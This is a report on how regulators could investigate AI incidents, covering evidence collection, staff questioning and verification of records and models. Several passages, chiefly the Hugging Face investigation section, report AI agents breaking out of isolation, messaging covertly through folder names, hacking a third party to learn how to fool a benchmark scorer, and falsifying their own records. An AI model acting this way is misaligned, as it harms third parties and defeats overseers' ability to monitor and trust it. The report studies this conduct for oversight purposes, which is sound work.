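In the hypothetical case, the company has probably repaired or dismantled the environment the agents escaped from, and nobody wants the agents to attack a real company again. To rerun the test, engineers would have to build a closed copy of the environment, with dummy servers in place of the other company's and fake passwords for the agents to find.

Competition practice deals with existing records, so it offers no model for this. Officials have a better argument under a law that lets them demand newly generated information, such as Britain's online safety law. Even then, they have to say which features of the original the copy must reproduce, and perhaps only the engineers know what those features were.

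The Hugging Face attack shows how a well-meant repair could make such a copy less faithful. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. An engineer who removed those tasks from the copy would improve the benchmark but also remove a likely cause of the attack.

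The size of the copy also matters. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the attack grew out of projects in which hundreds of them shared the work, so a small copy with five agents might not show the same behavior.

Before relying on a copy, officials can check whether it reproduces a known event, such as the agents discovering one another. If it doesn't, the copy may be inaccurate, or the model may have detected that it was being tested.

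### Finding and copying the records

Before exporting records, staff need a list of all the places where the systems write data, including places people don't usually think of as logs. OpenAI's agents wrote messages to one another in the cache of Artifactory, a store from which they were allowed to download software packages. They created folders and used the folder names as messages, so a request for chat logs would not have returned them.

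The officials then need to agree on a search with the engineers. Ideally, the officials choose the terms, an engineer runs them over the whole store, and both sides record the terms and the number of results. The engineers can explain the jargon, but they should not narrow the results to what they consider relevant before the officials have seen them.

The Commission's note sets out a fairly complete procedure for copying. Inspectors can make an exact duplicate of a storage device, including any deleted files they recover, and examining the duplicate counts as examining the original. They may keep a device under their control until the on-site inspection ends. The Commission cannot seize original documents, as the EU explained in a paper for the OECD, so the company can keep using its records.

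Inspectors may also export a whole item when only part of it is relevant. If one attachment to an email is relevant, they can take the email with all its attachments. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the transcript of the entire run, even if only one action looks suspicious, because the reason for that action may appear thousands of steps earlier.

Before the inspectors leave, the company can review their selection and object that an item is a confidential exchange with its lawyers, contains sensitive personal data or falls outside the inspection's subject. The inspectors then ask the company to sign the final list and give it a copy of everything listed. They take away two identical encrypted copies and wipe their own forensic equipment. An AI regulator could also require a hash of every file, computed before the file leaves the company's systems. Anyone could then confirm that the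 copy had not changed since, although a hash can't show that the original record was accurate.

### Taking the review off site

Officials rarely have time to read everything before they leave. The leading case on what they may do when that happens concerns Nexans, a French maker of power cables whose premises the Commission inspected in 2009 because it suspected a cartel.

On the third day, inspectors found that the contents of an employee's hard drive had been deleted after the inspection began, and they recovered some of the files. Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*, a legal blog post, reports that the inspectors then copied the drive and some other documents, sealed two copies in an envelope to take to Brussels, and gave a third to Nexans' lawyers. They opened the envelope a month later. Stibbe's *Home, but not alone* (2020), a law firm's account, adds that the review in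 Brussels took eight working days, with Nexans' lawyers present.

Nexans argued that the Commission should have examined the files before copying them, and should have finished the inspection at the company's premises. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected both arguments, as it explains in *The General Court confirms the fines of over €300 million* (2018). The Court of Justice dismissed Nexans's appeal on 16 July 2020, according to *CJEU Case C-606/18 P / Judgment* (2020), a record kept by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

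*European Commission's Investigative Powers In Dawn Raids Clarified* (Vanhanen, 2020) reports that the Court accepted that the Commission's powers have strict limits, but did not agree that it must therefore read them narrowly. Inspectors may copy data before assessing its relevance, provided they respect the company's rights of defence. Competition law does not expressly let them continue an inspection in Brussels, so the Court inferred that right from their other powers. According to Stibbe's summary, the move must make the inspection more effective or spare the company excessive disruption, and the Commission must repay any extra costs that result solely from it.

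The Commission's note now includes this in its procedure. The Commission invites the company to attend the opening of the envelope and the rest of the review. It can also return the envelope unopened, or leave it sealed with the company and come back later.

Red Bull, which the Commission inspected in March 2023, complained about the amount of data taken and the length of the review. According to an article on LexBlog, the General Court held that even a review lasting several weeks was proportionate, given how much electronic communication a modern company keeps. *Antitrust investigations* (General Court of the European Union, 2026) reports that Red Bull could recover only costs that arose exclusively because the inspection continued in Brussels. Red Bull has appealed and is seeking hundreds of thousands of euros, according to *Red Bull files appeal at top EU court over dawn raid costs* (Boyce,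 July 2026).

The same approach would suit AI transcripts. At about four characters a token, the 6.5 billion tokens in the hypothetical case would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick. The Commission could argue that the *Nexans* reasoning also covers inspections of AI systems under Article 75a of the AI Act, which gives officials a similar power to copy. Article 92, which covers evaluations of models, contains no express copying power from which a court could infer further powers.

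The lawyers' presence could reveal what the officials are looking for, though. A lawyer who watches officials read emails for eight days learns roughly what interests them. If the officials use an AI model to search transcripts, the lawyer can read their exact questions on the screen. The AI Act's rules let the Commission switch off a developer's logging to prevent this kind of exposure, so letting the developer's lawyers watch the same searches in Brussels would undermine that protection.

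### The Hugging Face investigation

The fullest example of outsiders working through a frontier developer's records was a voluntary arrangement. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the work began that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR took no payment apart from computing credits.

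They eventually established that about 1,200 agents, all supposed to be working in isolation, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

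OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had deployed them or was only testing them
- what instructions the agents received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents might have done something worse, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

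Shortly before, METR had published its view of what a proper investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and, by the end, had nearly complete transcripts, but it could not run the main model, and the role of training was out of scope.

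### How more data changed the findings

| Visit | Records available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then some 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
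| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196 transcripts, making about 1,300 after overlaps | How the joint projects developed, which agents wrote and read the messages, and that some agents had falsified small parts of their records |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that the agents had split up to post. METR counted only about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

The two sets of transcripts differed mainly in how OpenAI had chosen them. It assembled the first 285 by searching for signs of steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For the 1,196, it searched for the address of the agents' message board followed by "zz", the letters with which they began their messages. This later search didn't depend on anyone's idea of what the attack looked like, and METR could understand exactly what the search would miss.

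METR discovered the gap in the first set on its second visit, when it took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR found the authors of only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the first set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

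METR repeated the check on the larger set with a new sample of 100 messages. Its AI assistant found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages. METR believes it also identified the agents behind six more, leaving one unattributed. Some of those agents' transcripts ended early or were missing a section because the agent's workspace had reset. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

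The wider data also corrected a basic misreading. On the first two visits, METR had seen messages to and from "PHASEONE" and taken the word for a stage in some large project. On the third, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent and one of the main coordinators. It had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents and helped to organise the work on fooling the scorer.

### METR's limits and its critics

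Some agents communicated through other services, and agents had tampered with a small part of the records, so METR did not claim to have seen everything. It was more worried about its own method, because the transcripts were so long that it left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour over the full set of transcripts, but had no time to read much of the analysis from some of them.

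The AI agents made mistakes that METR was slow to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI agents also tended to take the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI summarizing this did not make clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

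OpenAI also had some control over what METR published. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 short passages of the agents' raw reasoning, whereas METR's private report had quoted more than 100. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. METR also admitted that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly because it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its findings.

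Even so, METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought in outsiders while still running its own investigation, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let METR analyse them quickly. Its researchers had made time to answer questions during a busy period.

Online critics of the report thought METR had been too generous. They objected that three people with seven questions were too few for an incident of this size, and that the agreed dates excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Some said an investigation is not independent if the company can redact the report and decline to invite the same people again. One wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as American air-crash investigators, by law if necessary. Others replied that OpenAI had let METR return twice when the data was insufficient, and that the report was much better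 than having only OpenAI's own account.

METR checked its data more carefully than the critics' harsher remarks suggest, and it was unusually frank about its report's weaknesses. But OpenAI decided whether METR could return with better data, and another company might have stopped after the first visit, when METR could conclude almost nothing.

### What a legal power would have changed

A regulator with inspection powers would have set its own questions and dates, as long as they served the purpose of the law. It could have asked about OpenAI's safeguards and the break-in to OpenAI's systems. It would also have faced no uncertainty about return visits, since it could have stayed until it had the information it needed.

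The selection of transcripts is a more mixed case. Competition inspectors search a company's data themselves, so officials with similar powers would not have had to accept a set that OpenAI had put together. But on the first day they might not have known what to search for, because the better search depended on knowing where the message board was and how messages on it began. METR asked for wider data on 3 August but offered to continue with what it had. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that a complete set would take much longer. A regulator could have insisted on the wider data, but it is hard to say whether the engineers, who were still investigating the attack themselves, could have delivered it before mid-August.

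A legal power might not have secured access to the main model. OpenAI had locked it away and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it, so a right to employee-level access would not have let the Commission use it either. The Commission would have had to ask for the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and have OpenAI restart the model in a secure environment. OpenAI could have replied that this was a research model never intended for release, and the AI Act's research exemption is most likely to apply to such models.

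METR could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not inspect it directly. OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. This was consistent with what METR had seen, but METR did not investigate it carefully. Officials with access to the hosting infrastructure might have checked the figure themselves, but they would have needed someone to guide them, and they would have been working in systems that the agents had recently broken into.

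OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, so redaction affected METR's readers more than METR itself. A regulator would not need the company's permission to write its findings, but it would still have to protect trade secrets when it published them, so the public might not have read much more of the agents' reasoning.

No legal power could have recovered the activity lost when an agent's workspace reset, or made the transcripts short enough for people to read. A regulator, too, would have had to use AI to read them, but it could at least have compared the results with those from another developer's model that had played no part in the attack.

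Some of what OpenAI did voluntarily is easy to write into an order. A regulator can demand processing speed, the removal of filters and, under some laws, the attendance of staff who know the system. The help METR got from the nine researchers it spoke with in some depth is harder to order. One of them went through the message store with METR to confirm that nearly 19 million entries outside METR's dataset did not look like deliberate messages. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 of the agents' actions, which METR used to test its method of estimating the times of the others.

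OpenAI's most useful contribution may have been its 12 August message, which confirmed that the transcripts it had supplied covered only about a third of the activity and offered a fuller set. METR had already suspected this, but on the basis of only 15 messages. In a formal investigation, the company's lawyers would probably not have let anyone send that calculation without first asking whether the regulator had requested it.

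## Questioning staff

In the hypothetical case, the logs and test results may show that someone switched off the filters against hacking the night before the agents escaped, but not why, or who else knew. To find out, the officials have to question people, some of whom will be reluctant to answer.

### Whom to ask

The engineers who ran a test know its settings, the errors they ignored and the faults they fixed by hand. They may not know why the company wanted the test or which risks it decided to accept. The managers who approved the test should know this, but they often have the technical details only from the engineers. Interviewing the engineers first therefore helps officials check a manager's account of what the team reported.

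Managers may also have received warnings that appear in none of the technical records. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The letter also cites The New York Times as reporting that the executives defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter in August without mentioning these warnings. If this account is right, an official relying on the company's written answers could easily have missed the warnings, but interviewing either employee would probably have revealed them.

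Former staff have no job to lose and no need to defend the company's decisions, but their knowledge goes out of date, and some own shares in the company or resent it. Ofcom can summon them during an investigation, but the power to question staff in Article 75a, reproduced in EU AI Act's *Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, probably does not cover people who have left. They can still volunteer.

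### Facts and admissions

An official can ask an engineer to explain something, such as why a log stops at 02:14, or to admit something, such as having known that the agents could reach the internet. The law treats these two kinds of request differently, and it gives individuals more protection than companies.

In the EU, the rule for companies comes from *Orkem* (Case 374/87), in which a chemical company challenged the European Commission's questions in a price-fixing investigation. A company must supply facts and documents even if they help to prove that it broke the law. But the Commission may not compel answers that might involve admitting an infringement, because the Commission has to prove the infringement itself. The official summary (Court of Justice of the European Union, 1989) sets out these reasons, which the Court also gave the same day in a parallel case brought by Solvay.

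The Court annulled three of the questions to Solvay and upheld the rest of the Commission's decision. *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, a case summary, gives an example of a question that went too far. The Commission had asked Orkem for details of "every step or concerted measure" it might have considered or adopted to support price initiatives. Orkem could hardly have listed such measures without admitting to taking part in price-fixing.

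Companies later asked for more protection and didn't get it. In Case T-112/98 (BAILII), the EU's lower court held that a company has a right of silence only to the extent set out in *Orkem*. The EU's current competition regulation repeats this limit in a recital, which an Advocate General quoted in a 2015 opinion to the Court of Justice of the European Union. These are all competition cases, but the Court of Justice based the rule on the rights of the defence, a general principle of EU law, so the same limit would probably apply when the Commission questions an AI developer.

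Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021) concerned a man whom the Italian financial regulator had fined €300,000 for insider dealing offences, and a further €50,000 for putting off a hearing several times and then declining to answer questions when he attended.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-481/19* (2021) explains that individuals may stay silent when their answers might establish their criminal liability or their liability for an offence that carries administrative sanctions of a criminal nature. But they may not refuse to appear or use delaying tactics. According to eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings*, the Court held that its case law on companies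 does not apply by analogy to individuals. An individual's right to silence covers admissions as well as plain facts that could later support a prosecution.

The AI Act's fines mainly target companies, so an engineer who wanted to rely on *DB v Consob* would usually have to point to another offence, such as hacking under national criminal law. In the hypothetical case, the agents broke into another company's servers, so an engineer could plausibly fear prosecution for hacking.

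In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence that could incriminate them, but it does not protect companies in this way. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a man who owned and ran two companies had to produce their records, even if doing so might incriminate him, because he held them on the companies' behalf. But prosecutors could not use his act of producing the records as evidence against him.

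In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), prosecutors required Webster Hubbell, a former Justice Department official, to search for documents in eleven broad categories. He produced 13,120 pages under a grant of immunity, and prosecutors used what they found to charge him with new offences. The Supreme Court held that they could not use the documents this way, because Hubbell had needed to use the contents of his own mind to identify them.

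Under these two decisions, an engineer who keeps the company's logs has to hand them over. The engineer may be able to refuse an order to search a personal phone and pick out every message about the test, because the selection would reveal what the engineer knew. That objection becomes weaker the more precisely investigators can describe a record they already know about. Neither decision requires the engineer to answer questions aloud if the answers could be incriminating.

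### Three questions about a model

The table applies these rules to three questions in the hypothetical case, on the assumption that the official can compel an answer. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can require a company to supply information and explain its system, but officials can only "ask" staff during an inspection, so an individual employee may not have to answer.

| Question | A company under EU law | An individual under EU law | An individual under US law |
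|---|---|---|---|
| What does this field in the log mean? | Must answer | Must normally answer | Must normally answer |
| Who approved the test, and what did they know about the filters? | Must answer, even if this helps to prove a breach | May stay silent if the facts could support a criminal-type penalty against that person | May refuse if the answer could help to convict that person |
| Did you know that the test was invalid? | May refuse if the answer might amount to admitting a breach | As above | As above |

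An American company could not refuse to answer even the third question on Fifth Amendment grounds. If answering might incriminate the obvious person to ask, the company has to find someone else who can answer for it.

The third question is also poor. "Invalid" is a conclusion, and an engineer who thought the test was flawed but still useful can honestly say no. An official would do better to ask when anyone first noticed that some of the tasks were impossible, where they wrote it down, who received the message, and what changed afterwards. Under *Orkem*, the Commission could put these questions to a company, then judge whether the company knew. An individual who might face prosecution could still refuse to answer.

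### Why staff hold back

Many employees who have no legal right to silence will still say as little as they can. Some are loyal to colleagues or think the investigation is unfair. Others have much of their wealth in the company's shares, which could lose value if the audit delays a release.

In 2024, OpenAI staff objected that the company had asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements linked to their shares, so speaking out could cost them a great deal of money, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* reports that OpenAI then dropped the clause, released most former employees from it, and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. At least one former employee said they had given up shares worth several times their family's net worth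 by refusing to sign.

Confidentiality agreements are a separate obstacle. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former staff complained that broad agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Such an agreement doesn't normally excuse someone from answering a lawful compulsory question, but an engineer may not know this or may be unsure whether a particular question is lawful. Officials can give each witness a short written notice that names the legal power and explains that the witness may answer despite the agreement.

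A company lawyer in the room may make a witness even more cautious, because the lawyer acts for the company and the witness can assume that managers will hear about the witness's answers. In the United States, the company controls the legal privilege over the witness's conversations with that lawyer, so it can later disclose them to the authorities without the witness's consent. Having a separate lawyer would help the witness, although the company often pays for that lawyer too.

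Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that insiders need a clear point of contact and legal protection before they will talk about problems. An inspector can fairly easily provide a point of contact by giving staff a name and a direct number, but legal protection has to come from legislation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni has said he also worked on investigating the attack.

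The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. In early September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on its report, as the suspected leaker. They saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

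According to CNBC (2026), Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Their own statements distinguish the reason OpenAI gave from the one they suspect. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he calls a pretext. Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He suspects the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

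Wang said OpenAI gave her a different explanation, that it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' version. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had found more than their public letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account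 itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence of the wider breach it alleges, but employers often have legal reasons to keep such evidence private. Using disappearing messages may have been ordinary security practice, as Korbak says, but it makes their contents harder to check.

The effect on other staff does not depend on which account is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal much the same. Both have an interest in the dispute, so their statements are weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. Still, some OpenAI staff have probably become more careful.

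The three fired researchers asked OpenAI, in a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic gave its staff a rule of this kind when it admitted METR that autumn, telling them to share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Such a rule protects engineers who follow it, but it would seriously limit an audit if the architecture made the model's reasoning harder to monitor and the auditor wanted to know how.

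An engineer who answers a formal question from an official with legal power during an inspection has an obvious defence if accused of using unsanctioned channels. METR could not offer staff this defence. Officials should therefore keep contact with staff formal where they can. If an engineer wants to talk privately, the official should first explain which reporting channel the law protects.

### What whistleblower law protects

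Laws on self-incrimination protect a witness from the state, but many engineers are more afraid of their employer. Whistleblower laws address that fear, although they were written for people who volunteer information.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation against workers who report a breach to their employer or directly to an authority, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. A confidentiality agreement generally can't make them liable for a disclosure that they had reasonable grounds to think was necessary to reveal the breach. If a worker is dismissed or otherwise disadvantaged after reporting a breach, the employer has to prove that it had good reasons unconnected with the report.

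California's SB 53 covers fewer people. It protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains test software might not be covered. Covered employees may disclose information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to deal with the problem, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it shows a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients. An employee dismissed for talking to METR would therefore get little help from SB 53, though one dismissed for warning a manager would have a better case if the warning was serious enough to qualify.

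Whether these laws cover compelled answers depends partly on what the witness is asked. The directive defines reporting as communicating information on breaches and doesn't require it to be voluntary. An engineer who answers an inspector's question by saying that the company hid an incident could therefore claim protection. It is less clear that someone who only explains a field in a log has reported a breach. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it protects only disclosures that reveal a danger or a violation. It covers disclosures to federal authorities such as the FTC, but does not list the European Commission or Ofcom.

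An older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, expressly protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, but it also requires them to have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law. An engineer whose answers annoy a manager but reveal nothing illegal may therefore have less protection than one who exposes a crime. A law that compels staff to answer could fix this by forbidding retaliation for any truthful answer to an official.

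### Getting useful answers

Officials should interview witnesses separately, ideally on the same day, before the witnesses can compare accounts. Suppose an engineer says that the manager ordered the filters turned off, and the manager claims not to have known until after the escape. Officials can use each account to decide what to look for in the other person's messages. A lawyer who sits in on every interview can tell one witness what another has said. Officials often can't exclude that lawyer, but they can ask the company to provide separate lawyers for people whose interests may conflict.

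A joint session works better than separate interviews for learning how a large system works, because each engineer may understand only one part of it. Officials can hold the joint session first and save questions about who knew what for later.

It also helps to show the witness a record. Most managers will say yes if asked whether someone supervised the test properly. An official might instead show the manager an alert from 02:14 that nobody opened until 09:30, and ask who was on duty and what that person would have seen. The official can also include a few questions whose answers are already in the logs. A witness who gets those wrong may be mistaken or dishonest, and either way the official should rely less on their other answers.

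A reluctant witness may find it easier to show something than to describe it, because carrying out a routine task feels less like accusing a colleague. For example, an engineer asked to list the stored versions of a model might mention the three that seem relevant, but may show nine when asked to open the storage system and display them. The official can then ask about the six the engineer hadn't mentioned.

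It is hard to punish an engineer for not mentioning a more capable version if nobody asked about one. The official should therefore ask directly whether other versions exist and whether any of them is better at the task. An engineer who knows of a better version then has to disclose it, refuse to answer or lie. A useful last question is what the engineer would have examined in the official's place.

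After the interview, the official should write down the important answers and have the witness correct and sign them. If the official wants to use the answers against the company, the company should confirm them too. In EU competition inspections, when officials question an employee who isn't authorised to speak for the company, they must give the company time to correct or add to the answers. The company's lawyers may use that time to soften a candid remark, but the officials add the correction to the original record, so they can compare the two.

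Apollo Research, an evaluator spending four months inside OpenAI, accepted a stricter condition, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. A regulator shouldn't need the company's consent to use what a witness said, but it would be wise to look for independent proof too.

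### When staff don't know

When a witness from an AI company says "I don't know", the answer is increasingly likely to be true, though the witness may still be hiding something. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and another who says that staff now have to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced. In August 2026, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work. Under its definition, a person supervises that work and approves the results but need not understand them.

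Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining human attention in more than 2,000 open-source code repositories from AI organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This is only suggestive, since reviewers may comment less for other reasons and the companies' private code may differ. The share of changes without detected AI use that got a human review stayed at about 80%, so reviewers still seem to be approving the code but writing much less about it.

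In a proposed procedure called a comprehension audit, independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it without telling the team. They then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. If they learned something only after finishing the work, they must say so.

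At least one person in the room has to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its main decisions. The standard for results is lower, and nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, because often no one in the industry can. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its authority to release anything.

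Auditors can detect a widespread problem by examining a random sample of the work. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming that failures are independent and that an audit always recognises one. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, 17 audits have about a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits.

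An official could use much of this method in an inspection. In the hypothetical case, the engineer who approved the test environment might have to explain, without help, the network rule that let the agents out. If nobody on the team can explain it, the official still won't know how the rule worked, but will have learned something important about how the company manages risk.

Bodkin and colleagues want these meetings to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review. A regulator collecting evidence for a fine can't easily promise the company a blameless meeting, and a witness who risks prosecution may be entitled to say nothing. The regulator could at least promise not to use the answers against the individuals who gave them, a protection that British workplace safety law already provides for compelled answers. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues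 admit that their grading criteria are immature.

When the engineer really doesn't know, the official should ask for the transcript of the session in which the AI wrote the code. It may show what the engineer asked for, what the AI proposed, and whether anyone questioned it before approving the change.

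## Checking that the evidence is genuine and complete

By this stage, the officials in the hypothetical case have logs, test results and signed statements, nearly all of them from the company under investigation. Comparing witnesses' accounts may expose a false statement, but it can't show whether the engineers loaded the right model. The company may have run a different model from the one that escaped, or handed over only the records that favour it. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

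All of this can happen without dishonesty. An engineer can load the wrong version by accident, a search can miss a folder, and a model can detect that it is being tested, even in a test designed in good faith.

### A different model

Officials who use a model through an API can't see what produced its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines companies that secretly serve a different model from the one they bill for. According to the paper, they are hard to catch because customers can't access the weights or the machines. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because the answer depends on its training and instructions.

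A statistical check compares the answers with those of a reference copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check that needs only the text of the replies. It works less well if the company substitutes another model for only a few requests. It also has to allow for honest differences in how companies run the same model, which can look like substitution. *API-TAIL* accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for any honest company. That may be good enough for a customer deciding whether to complain, but a regulator would need stronger evidence before accusing anyone. For a secret frontier model, the company would have to supply the reference copy.

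*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing a model for dangerous behaviour can reveal faults but can't confirm that the model in service is the one the company says it is.

On the premises, officials can compute a hash of the weights and compare it with the one the company recorded when it launched the agents. If nobody recorded a hash at launch, officials can only show that the file hasn't changed since a hash was first recorded. A hash identifies a file on a disk, so officials still have to establish that this file is producing the answers.

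*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to make that connection. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. With each answer, it commits to the scores from which the model chose each token. An auditor can then pick answers at random and check that the committed model produced them. The records take up about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. The 6.5 billion tokens in the hypothetical case would therefore need about 6.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

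*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running the whole test inside secure hardware, which would sign a statement of what it ran. But neither method can identify a model that ran last July if the method was not in use then. So a regulator that wants this kind of proof has to require developers to prepare for it before anything goes wrong.

Without such preparation, the officials can have an engineer feed the model some inputs from the original transcripts and compare its answers with the recorded ones. Small differences are normal, but large ones need an explanation.

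### A favourable selection

To check whether an export is complete, officials can list events that should have left a record, pick some at random and look for their records. If a share *f* of the records is missing, *n* checks find at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the same formula as for comprehension audits. For a 95% chance of finding a gap, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

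| Share of records missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the archive hardly matters, so 59 checks work about as well for a million records as for ten thousand. If all 59 records turn up, some others could still be missing, but the officials would probably have detected a loss of 5% or more.

Random checks are unlikely to find a few carefully chosen deletions. If someone removed the ten most damaging records out of 10,000, 59 random checks would have about a 6% chance of finding a gap. The officials should therefore also check every record from the most important period, such as the night someone switched off the filters.

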